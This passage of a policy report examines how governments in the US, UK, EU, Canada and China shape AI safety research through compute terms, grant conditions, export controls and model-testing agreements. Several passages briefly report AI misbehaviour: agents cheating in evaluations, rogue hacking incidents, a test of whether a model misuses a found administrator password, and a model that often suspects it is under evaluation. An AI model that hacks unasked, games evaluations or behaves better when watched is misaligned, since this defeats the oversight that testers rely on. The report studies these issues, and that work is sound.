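Another term requires users running AI to follow "any governmental guidance" as well as the law. Governments can issue guidance without a vote in Parliament, so ministers can easily change what users may do. There is no sign that they have done this to restrict safety research. The university can also amend its terms by posting a new version online, though it must give notice of important changes. It may suspend a user's access if it or UKRI thinks the user is breaking the terms. Unlike DSIT's sample grant agreement, the terms make users liable for damage to reputation only when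 it results from a breach.

Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in April 2026, wrote that AIRR users must obey copyright law and need a licence to train AI on protected works unless an exception applies (Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

NAIRR has no single equivalent contract, because users also accept the rules of whichever machine they are assigned. For several NSF-funded machines, those rules include ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which requires users to keep verifiable details of their identity and employer up to date.

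| | Political, or open to political use | Commercial | Ordinary security and research rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Focus areas; the operations centre's dependence on "NAIRR priorities" | Model licences; credits for topics that companies choose | Verified identity; open results; citizenship checks for a few machines |
| AIRR | Priority areas; the ministry's part in final decisions; pauses; duty to follow government guidance | Ban on commercial use; limits on subsidies to businesses | Approved projects only; approved data locations; export controls |
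| Genesis Mission | List of challenges; possible control by an appointee | Rules on owning and licensing inventions | Vetting of users; cybersecurity; export controls |

### Nationality and security checks

Most NAIRR machines are open to foreign citizens who work through an eligible American organisation. A few federal facilities restrict access by citizenship, so applicants must list the nationality of team members who need accounts there. A foreign student rejected by one facility may still be able to use another NAIRR machine. Researchers cannot join a project through a British university, whatever their nationality, because every user must work through an organisation based in the United States.

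Under the terms for Isambard in Britain, special rules control the use of the system by "nationals of certain countries". The terms refer to British sanctions, US export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and of technology with military uses, rather than listing the countries. The American rules are probably relevant because the machine's processors are American. Users must also answer the university's security questions accurately and exchange data only with locations that it or UKRI has approved.

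These checks are mostly ordinary security rules that come largely from standing law and apply equally to a study of deception and a study of batteries. But governments choose which countries and technologies to control, and those choices change with foreign policy. The checks can also alter a project even if no one objects to its subject. If the only person on the deception team who can train the model cannot get an account, the team may have to replace her or give up the experiment. She may not be able to help from outside either, because export controls also apply when the team shares the machine's output.

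## Agreements between governments and AI companies

Public supercomputers let safety researchers examine openly available models, but companies usually keep their most capable models on their own machines. A government that wants to test one of these before release needs the company's consent or a law that compels it. The United States has relied on consent, through agreements that officials call voluntary. In June 2026, however, an order from the Commerce Department led a company to take two models offline, and companies have negotiated every later agreement knowing this could happen again.

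### What each side brings

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public version of a model normally refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, so a tester who gets only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. With the safeguards reduced or removed, testers can measure the model's knowledge. They can then restore the safeguards and see how easily an attacker gets around them.

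The government contributes specialists and classified knowledge to testing. A company's chemists can check a model's account of a nerve agent against published papers, but it might take a government chemist with a security clearance to recognise the step at which real weapons programmes have failed. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

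The government can also offer political goodwill. A company on good terms with officials can expect them to hear its views when they consider new rules, export licences or contracts. The public announcements include no such promise, but goodwill gives the government much of its bargaining power, because a company can hire other testers but cannot get the government's goodwill elsewhere.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

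The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements were memoranda of understanding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that such memoranda are not legally binding. In May 2026 the institute's successor, CAISI, added agreements with three more companies and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The table shows what NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* and its 2026 announcement disclose.

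| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; revised terms for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release |
| Subjects | Capabilities and safety risks "across a range of risk areas", and ways to reduce them | Capabilities and risks related to national security; international AI competition |
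| Other testers | UK AISI, which was to help with feedback | Evaluators from across the US government |
| Who may publish results | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Full text | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Without the texts of the agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether the government may publish a bad result when the company objects. The first agreements evidently allowed some publication, because in late 2024 the American and British institutes released joint results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. A company could fairly object to a public report on a product it had not yet announced, but that objection no longer applies once the product is on sale.

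The 2024 agreements can fairly be called voluntary. NIST announced no such agreement with Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI for the next 20 months, and there is no public sign that the government penalised them for it. They probably had less freedom to refuse the agreements announced in May 2026. Axios noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. The talks must have begun earlier, so those reports cannot explain the agreements on their own. But a company that expected compulsory checks had good reason to accept voluntary ones while it could still negotiate the terms.

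### What the tests leave out

According to NIST's current web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tests still concentrate on the cyber, biological and chemical risks that Lutnick named in 2025. These risks mainly concern what a model could help a malicious person do. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress quotes, also covers malfunctions, including loss of control over advanced AI, and harms from widespread adoption of AI, such as mass job losses.

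Testers need different experiments to measure how well a model can hack and whether it would hack without being asked. To measure skill, they might ask it to break into a practice network and count how often it succeeds. To see whether it would hack unasked, they could give it a dull maintenance task, leave an administrator's password where it might find it, and watch whether it uses the password to finish faster. A weaker model might use the password more often than a highly skilled one. In 2026 companies disclosed several of what the Center for American Progress called "rogue model hacking incidents", so the second experiment addresses a danger that has already appeared.

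The centre lists "covert, malicious behavior" among its subjects, but only in its work on adversaries' systems. Research on an American model with hidden aims would have to fall under another subject. The listed risks do not include unfair outputs.

There is a good case for this focus, because the government has secret knowledge about weapons but none about hiring software, which universities can test themselves. The narrowing also began before President Trump's second term, as the joint tests of 2024 dealt mainly with biology, cyberattacks and software development. The centre's staff have also worked outside the list, publishing research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. The focus matters most for questions that outsiders cannot investigate, such as whether an unreleased model deceives its operators, because the public has to rely on the company's own answer if the government does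 not investigate.

### Control of the tester

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, but he was out after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department said it had thanked Burns and decided to go in another direction while he was still being brought on board.

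A former employee might favour an old employer or own shares in it, so Burns's background was a reasonable concern. The usual remedy is to sell the shares and keep out of decisions about the company. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, but the Post's account mentions only Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration in court. If that account is right, his removal seems to have resulted more from the dispute than from a general rule on conflicts of interest. The removal also left the centre without a director who had researched how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

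Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but ABC News later reported that the centre still had no permanent director.

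Officials also told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reports at the end of June (Senator Budd's office (2026)). The centre did release an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. If officials let it publish on Chinese models but not American ones, its readers would learn only about the flaws of the Chinese ones. However, one report is not enough to show that such a policy exists.

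### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed that executive order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP.

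The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones are covered. NIST's director is only consulted on the framework, and the order does not mention CAISI. Read literally, the order would not cover a model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Critics in Tech Policy Press objected to giving an intelligence agency this role because outsiders would not learn what its tests found.

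The order also gave OMB 30 days to find out whether any federal grant programmes had money for applicants developing advanced AI tools to detect software vulnerabilities. Teams that study these vulnerabilities may therefore have gained a new source of funding. The order contains no similar instruction for work on deception or fairness.

The order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, since that would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about which models would face scrutiny (PBS). An analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute.

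The order's ban on licensing applies only to the section that sets up the framework. Another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and this order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls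 Directive"*.

The US government said it feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied" and blamed Anthropic's poor communication (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to resolve the problem.

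The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, which is not how safety researchers use the word (Bove, 2026).

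Stronger safeguards may well have made the models safer. But Anthropic had to either accept the government's terms or keep its best products off the market, so any cooperation it promised that month should not be called voluntary. Outside researchers had no choice. A team halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 would have lost nearly three weeks, and if Anthropic had found a way to exclude only foreigners, a Canadian doctoral student on that team might have lost access while her colleagues continued.

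OpenAI faced milder pressure two weeks after the order to Anthropic. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (RANE 2026). Axios reported that the administration approved a broad launch in early July. OpenAI could legally have refused the request to limit the launch, but it had just seen the Commerce Department act against a competitor.

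Analysts on the left and right concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. A writer for the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and repeated the argument in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objected that no public rules constrained the president, who could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

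### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July and reviewed it with invited companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and jointly sent back edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, so the largest developers had some say in the terms. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, and the White House decided not to publish it (Fortune, 2026). A small developer that was not invited could not accept the framework or find out whether it would cover its next model.

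The public knows about Trump's AI framework only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that, according to sources, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had used them. Officials reportedly urged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a nearly finished model is more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found, since a company four weeks from launch will be reluctant to retrain.

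Safety researchers outside government seem to gain little. Under the June order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, so a bank or an electricity company is a more obvious choice of trusted partner than a university group studying deception.

On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Trump administration's AI testing framework, its legal basis and the names of its participants (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to release the framework. On 30 October, the government refused to release the information, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information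 on AI Testing Framework*).

White House officials withheld all 30 records they had found on the AI framework, totalling 60 pages, according to the government index summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They withheld the seven-page framework itself on several grounds, including that disclosure could gravely damage national security. Asked about legal authority, they pointed to a draft executive order from May, which they also withheld.

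The other 28 records are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch. These messages are hard to reconcile with the official's denial to CNBC, unless approving a company's first customers is different from approving the release, a difference that is small for a company waiting to sell its model.

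Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing the threshold would show foreign rivals what the NSA can measure, and a company's customer list is ordinarily confidential. But *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) points out that the June order classified the test and the threshold, not the framework. Officials could presumably keep both secret and still publish the rules on how long a review lasts, who takes part and how a company can contest the outcome. Until they do, outsiders cannot check whether companies are free to leave the arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology (Fortune, 2026).

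### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter described in November. The first firm dates came on 3 December, when Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

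The companies therefore have four weeks to hire auditors, who will start work before they know the standards. A company could use that time to agree on a narrow task with its auditors, such as checking who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and later argue that the audit was complete. If the standards are broad, auditors might look at problems that CAISI's tests leave out, including whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being watched. Much will depend on whether auditors may publish their findings and who can dismiss them.

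The Accord is closer to a free choice than the arrangements of June, since no company had to take a product off the market to join. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not among the six signatories, which suggests that a large company can stay out of the Accord, at least for now. Still, each signatory had seen the government restrict Anthropic three months earlier. A company that declined would have done so in front of the president, without knowing how he might respond.

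### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the company set the conditions. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had been the first AI company to have its models integrated into the government's classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

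Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement, and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The first is an ordinary safety argument, since engineers often refuse to certify a part for a use it cannot withstand. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in either way, but would accept no limits beyond the law and would not let a supplier dictate how it operated. A commander in the middle of an operation cannot stop to ask whether a company approves of a particular use, and voters cannot remove a company's board as they can a government.

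On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic declined, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Officials usually reserve that label for foreign adversaries (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). OpenAI signed its own contract with the Defense Department soon afterwards (Brookings).

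The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, as any customer may when it dislikes a seller's terms. The designation went further because it can also lead defence contractors to drop Anthropic's products. It also seemed inconsistent with the government's other conduct. In May a Commerce spokesperson confirmed that CAISI's partnership with Anthropic was continuing, so the Commerce Department was testing the company's models for national security while the Pentagon treated the company as a security risk.

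Two courts have reached opposite results on separate designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models posed a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, because a company that can correct a dangerous fault in its model can also change the model in ways its customer dislikes.

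On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, and no later decision had been reported by early December. A company considering a safety limit on military use now has to weigh the risk of receiving the same label, even though one court has found that the government applied it unlawfully. The White House has denied any link between this dispute and the June export controls.

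### Britain's agreements

Britain has published more of its agreements with AI companies than the United States has. Its memoranda with Anthropic, from February 2025, and OpenAI, from July 2025, are on the government's website, and neither is legally binding. They deal partly with safety but mainly with economic growth and the use of AI in public services. The OpenAI memorandum covers both investment in infrastructure and the sharing of technical information with UK AISI, so a minister who wants the investment has a reason to hope that the institute's report on the company's latest model raises few concerns. The government does not appear to have published the detailed terms on which the institute tests unreleased models.

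The institute has nevertheless used its access to study questions outside the American centre's listed risks. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, it reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 it had tested before release considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the finding casts doubt on other safety results, including Anthropic's own.

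"Voluntary" fits the British arrangements better, largely because Britain has less power over the companies. It could restrict a model's use at home, but it has no practical way to take an American model offline worldwide. Its access also depends on decisions made in Washington. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The institute's test of Mythos 5.2 suggests that no complete ban on sharing was in force by the autumn. If the White House imposed one, British testers would lose early access even if the company wanted to grant it.

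## Funding conditions in the European Union, Canada and China

Governments outside the United States and Britain also attach political terms to research money, often with the opposite aims. In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST deleted "AI fairness" from its agreement with research partners. That same year, the European Union required universities to have a gender equality plan to receive funding, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute treated bias and discrimination as risks its researchers should study. China's regulators were more concerned with whether AI systems obeyed the state's rules on political content.

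### The European Union's research programme

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, began with a budget of about €95 billion. An EU regulation sets its basic rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses annexes to each work programme to add more detailed rules on who may apply and how it evaluates applications, according to its *General Introduction* to the work programme for 2026 and 2027.

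Since 2022, universities, research organisations and public bodies have needed a gender equality plan to receive an EU research grant, including one for AI safety. The head of the institution must sign the plan, and the institution must publish it, provide staff or money for it, collect data on employees by sex, and offer training on gender equality. The Commission recommends but does not require further measures, for example on harassment and on the balance of men and women in senior posts.

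The start-up needs no plan because companies are exempt. The university in Toronto needs one because the rule covers countries associated with Horizon Europe, and Canada joined part of the programme in 2024. The plan concerns the university as an employer, so the team can run its experiment just as it would without one.

President Trump's order of August 2025, by contrast, forbids using US grants to promote the view that sex is not binary. The two rules do not strictly conflict, because one governs a university's staff policy and the other governs how a grant is used. But a university that wanted money from both funders would probably word its published plan carefully.

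The Commission's standard grant agreement also requires recipients to respect the EU's basic values, which include human dignity, democracy, equality, the rule of law and the rights of minorities. The Commission may reduce the grant if a recipient breaks this clause. The values come from the EU's founding treaty, which the member states can change only unanimously, so a new Commission cannot rewrite them.

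The values clause would rarely cause problems for the hospital project. For example, a finding that the agents hid more mistakes in the records of an ethnic minority would fit the EU's stated values well. The clause might be harder to apply to a university whose staff campaigned against minority rights, because it binds the whole institution and its wording is very general. It resembles the British rule against bringing DSIT into disrepute in that respect, but a court could use a large body of European case law to decide what the values mean.

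### Civilian research and the Hungarian exclusion

The Horizon Europe regulation requires funded research to focus exclusively on civil applications. A project to test whether a hospital's AI agent hides its mistakes would qualify, even though an army could later use the published test on its own agents. A project to study almost the same question in an agent that selects military targets would not qualify, and its applicants would have to turn to the EU's separate defence fund or a national ministry.

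The Commission proposed in 2025 to loosen this restriction. One proposal would let the EU's investment scheme for start-ups support technologies with military uses. Another would allow research with both civil and military uses in the programme that succeeds Horizon Europe in 2028. Safety teams could gain, since armed forces have good reason to want AI systems that do not deceive their operators. The teams might also come under pressure to design tests around military needs.

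A decision by Hungary's government led the EU to exclude certain Hungarian institutions from new funding, which affects their researchers. Hungary had handed most of its universities to public interest trusts, some with senior politicians on their boards. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, banned EU bodies from making new funding commitments to these trusts or the institutions they run. It considered that the arrangement created a risk of conflicts of interest in spending EU money. The Commission found in December 2024 that Hungary's changes to the law did not go far enough, and the ban lasts until the Council lifts it.

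While the ban applies, a trust-run university in Budapest can join the hospital project only without EU money. If its share of the work costs €400,000, it has to find that sum elsewhere or leave the work to a partner. The ban applies regardless of how good its researchers are or what they think of the Hungarian government. A university that the state still runs directly could take part as normal.

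The EU's work programme for 2026 and 2027 also limits the participation of organisations established in China, or controlled by Chinese entities, in "innovation actions", according to Corvinus University's *Key changes in the Horizon Europe 2026-2027 Work Programme*. These are projects close to the market, such as prototypes and large trials. If the Spanish start-up had a Chinese owner, the team would need to check this rule before applying for such a grant.

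The EU's rules push researchers to publish. A May 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) requires applicants to submit a plan for using and sharing their results. NIST's 2023 consortium agreement, by contrast, required members to withhold some results.

### Europe's supercomputers

EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, participating countries and industry, provides the EU's public supercomputers. Its 2021 regulation directed these machines to civilian uses. In 2024 the EU amended the regulation to create "AI Factories", which combine supercomputers with technical support, and gave start-ups and small companies privileged access to them.

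The Spanish start-up may therefore find it easier to get computing time than the university in Paris, although EuroHPC also runs calls for scientists and for projects that already have EU grants. The preference reflects industrial policy rather than a view about safety. A university safety team would still have to compete for the time that favoured users left over, as in the British calls.

### Canada's rule on foreign affiliations

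Canada's main political condition is that, since May 2024, federal funders have refused grants for sensitive technology if anyone on the team currently works at or receives support from certain foreign institutions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) relies on one list of sensitive research areas and another of universities, institutes and laboratories that have ties to foreign military or security bodies and could threaten Canada's national security.

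The policy is officially "country-agnostic", but in January 2024 its list of institutions had roughly 90 entries from China, 11 from Iran and six from Russia, according to The Peak's *Feds list over 100 foreign institutions deemed security risks for tech research*. AI is one of the sensitive areas.

An AI safety team first has to decide whether its work advances a sensitive technology or only uses one. A new training method that makes language models less likely to deceive people would probably count as an advance, since it adds to knowledge of how to build such models. The policy would not cover a sociologist who interviews people about their use of chatbots. A team that builds a new test for hidden aims in models falls between these cases. It could argue that it only examines existing models, but a developer might use the test to build better ones.

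If the work counts as an advance, everyone with a named role must sign a statement that they have no current job, appointment or research post at a listed institution and receive no support from one. Support includes money and free equipment, software or laboratory space. The rest of the team, including students, must also comply throughout the grant. Past links do not disqualify anyone, so a doctoral student who once studied at a listed Chinese university can join the team, but one who still holds a visiting post there must give it up or stay off the team.

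The funders check a random sample of grants after awarding them. They send the signed statements, with each project's title and public abstract, to Public Safety Canada. A researcher who gave false information may have to repay money or may lose the right to apply for federal funding, permanently in serious cases. The funders also sample projects whose applicants said the policy did not apply, so the team with the test for hidden aims might learn that officials disagreed only after winning its grant.

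Federally funded partnerships with companies are also subject to separate national security guidelines, described in UBC's *Canadian Research Security Policies + Guidelines*. The government now uses the same list of sensitive areas for both sets of rules, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Federal Policies*.

The affiliation rule exists for ordinary security reasons, since a foreign army could benefit from research funded by Canadian taxpayers. It fits safety research less well, because Canada may want Chinese developers to adopt a good method for preventing deception by AI systems. The policy makes no exception for safety research, though it does not forbid researchers from reading, citing or openly publishing anything.

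The policy covers applications to Canada's three federal granting councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation. CIFAR, the research organisation that distributes many of the country's AI safety grants, is not one of these bodies, and its 2025 call for safety projects does not mention the policy.

### Who chooses Canada's safety topics

The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and divided its research into two streams. CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose, while the National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects that the government directs. Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* gives cybersecurity as an example of the government-directed work. The council's president, Mitch Davies, said that the council would work on AI systems "crucial to government priorities and Canada's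 innovation objectives", according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024).

This division makes it easier to see where politics affects funding. A minister who wants a study of attacks on power stations can order one from the National Research Council without interfering in an open competition. The separation is incomplete because the council also sits on the body that helps assess CIFAR's applications.

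CIFAR's programme received C$27 million. Its scientific directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, made some politically sensitive choices themselves. According to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, they decided to concentrate first on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and discrimination, and to leave the possible threat to human survival until later. They also declined to fund research on AI's environmental effects, to save money and keep the programme focused on safety.

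That exclusion may frustrate a researcher who studies the energy use of data centres as much as a ministerial ban would. But two academics announced it at a public webinar and gave their reasons, and a critic could argue with them without challenging the government.

The directors took their early topics partly from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led. Bengio also leads one of the first ten projects, which studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Another of the ten is developing a tool to detect foreign interference, CKOM reported. Nothing suggests favouritism, since Bengio is among the most prominent researchers in the field. But in a small country, some of the experts who choose the topics will also be applicants, so their interests, like those of ministers, can shape a programme.

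These grants carry few conditions. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call for researchers in the social sciences and humanities, offered up to $70,000 a year for up to two years. Applicants had to explain how their project addressed the institute's priorities, which include alignment, synthetic content and the oversight of risk. The suggested questions ranged from the lessons of nuclear governance to the equal distribution of AI's benefits, and CIFAR also welcomed topics it had not listed.

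The programme's research council and outside experts scored the proposals. Potential benefit to society counted for 35% of the marks, originality and significance for 25%, and the applicants' research record for 15%. Feasibility and the mix of disciplines made up the rest. Judgements about what benefits society can be political, so the criterion with the most marks leaves the most room for assessors' own opinions. However, the assessors are mainly researchers, and ministers have no vote under the call.

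Winners must report after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing, and must present their findings to the research council and at an annual meeting. The call does not require them to submit articles for approval and has no rule on reputation, though the final grant agreements may add terms. CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight, worth more than $1 million in total, according to Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

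The tightest practical limit is on computing. Recipients may spend at most 20% of a project's costs on it, or $28,000 for the largest possible grant. At an illustrative price of $3.50 per GPU hour, that would buy 8,000 hours, under 3% of what the deception study in the British example needed. Many social science projects need little computing, so the cap will not restrict them. Researchers on a larger technical project would have to apply for time on Canada's academic supercomputers, which the Digital Research Alliance of Canada allocates through an annual competition.

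Canada's federal government promised $2 billion for AI computing in its 2024 budget and later set aside up to $300 million of that to help small and medium-sized companies pay for computing. Papernot told the webinar that the $2 billion was "really just keeping us afloat".

### What Chinese safety researchers study

AI safety research in China has grown quickly. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counted nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced models in a May 2024 report. It counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Over the same two years, the number of research groups it considered important rose from 11 to 28.

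These figures make it hard to argue that political control has prevented safety research in China, but they show little about how that control shapes the research. The two later counts each cover a single month, which may have been unusually busy or quiet. Paper counts also leave out projects that researchers decided against, and they don't measure funding.

Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes that laboratory as a government-backed institution whose main purpose is to support China's AI industry. It has built a widely used platform for testing models and a set of safety tests, although safety is not its stated focus.

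Chinese researchers study many of the same dangers as their Western colleagues. By 2024, Concordia AI found that they were paying more attention to whether models seek power or help people make chemical and biological weapons. Earlier tests had dealt mainly with toxic, biased or forbidden content. Work on the internal mechanisms of advanced models seemed more limited. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of basic research, has supported some research in that direction through a major programme on explainable AI.

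China's official priorities are more mixed. In 2026 a national standards committee listed the safety of AI agents, safeguards on models and data security among its priorities, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (#26). A leading state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term (*AI Safety in China* #24). In September 2026, however, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to biological risks (*AI Safety in China*).

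These statements concern standards and governance, so they are indirect evidence of what the state funds. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), observers at a major AI conference in Shanghai in 2026 thought the authorities still cared mainly about information security and political content. They also found that leading Chinese companies generally treated safety as a legal duty rather than a research aim of their own.

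Measures that China adopted in 2023 require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", so "safety" can include obedience to political rules. A company that tests whether its chatbot refuses to discuss a banned subject is doing safety work in this sense, though a Western researcher might record the same refusal as censorship. The measures exempt systems that a laboratory does not offer to the public, so a university team can experiment on a private model that does not meet the requirement.

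### Chinese duties and missing terms

China's science law, as revised in 2021, places all scientific work, whether or not it concerns AI, under the overall leadership of the Communist Party. In practice, the law leaves officials and institutions to decide what this requires of a particular team.

In April 2026, the Chinese government issued more specific rules on the ethical review of AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. General rules from 2023 already required outside experts to carry out a second review before an institution developed certain technologies, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions in dangerous settings.

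A second review has an obvious safety purpose, and many Western researchers would welcome one for a model designed to manipulate people. It also lets the authorities block persuasion research for political reasons. The rules specify the technology but not the political views it might spread, so the outcome depends largely on the experts and the officials who appoint them.

Researchers who dislike such conditions have few other sources of money. EconoTimes reported that Nick Corvino, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to all kinds of scientific research. No available figure shows how much of this went to AI safety.

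Political conditions also apply to private funding in China. Since a 2023 amendment, China's charity law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A foreign charity must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. An American foundation therefore could not send a grant directly to an independent researcher in Shanghai, as it could to one in London.

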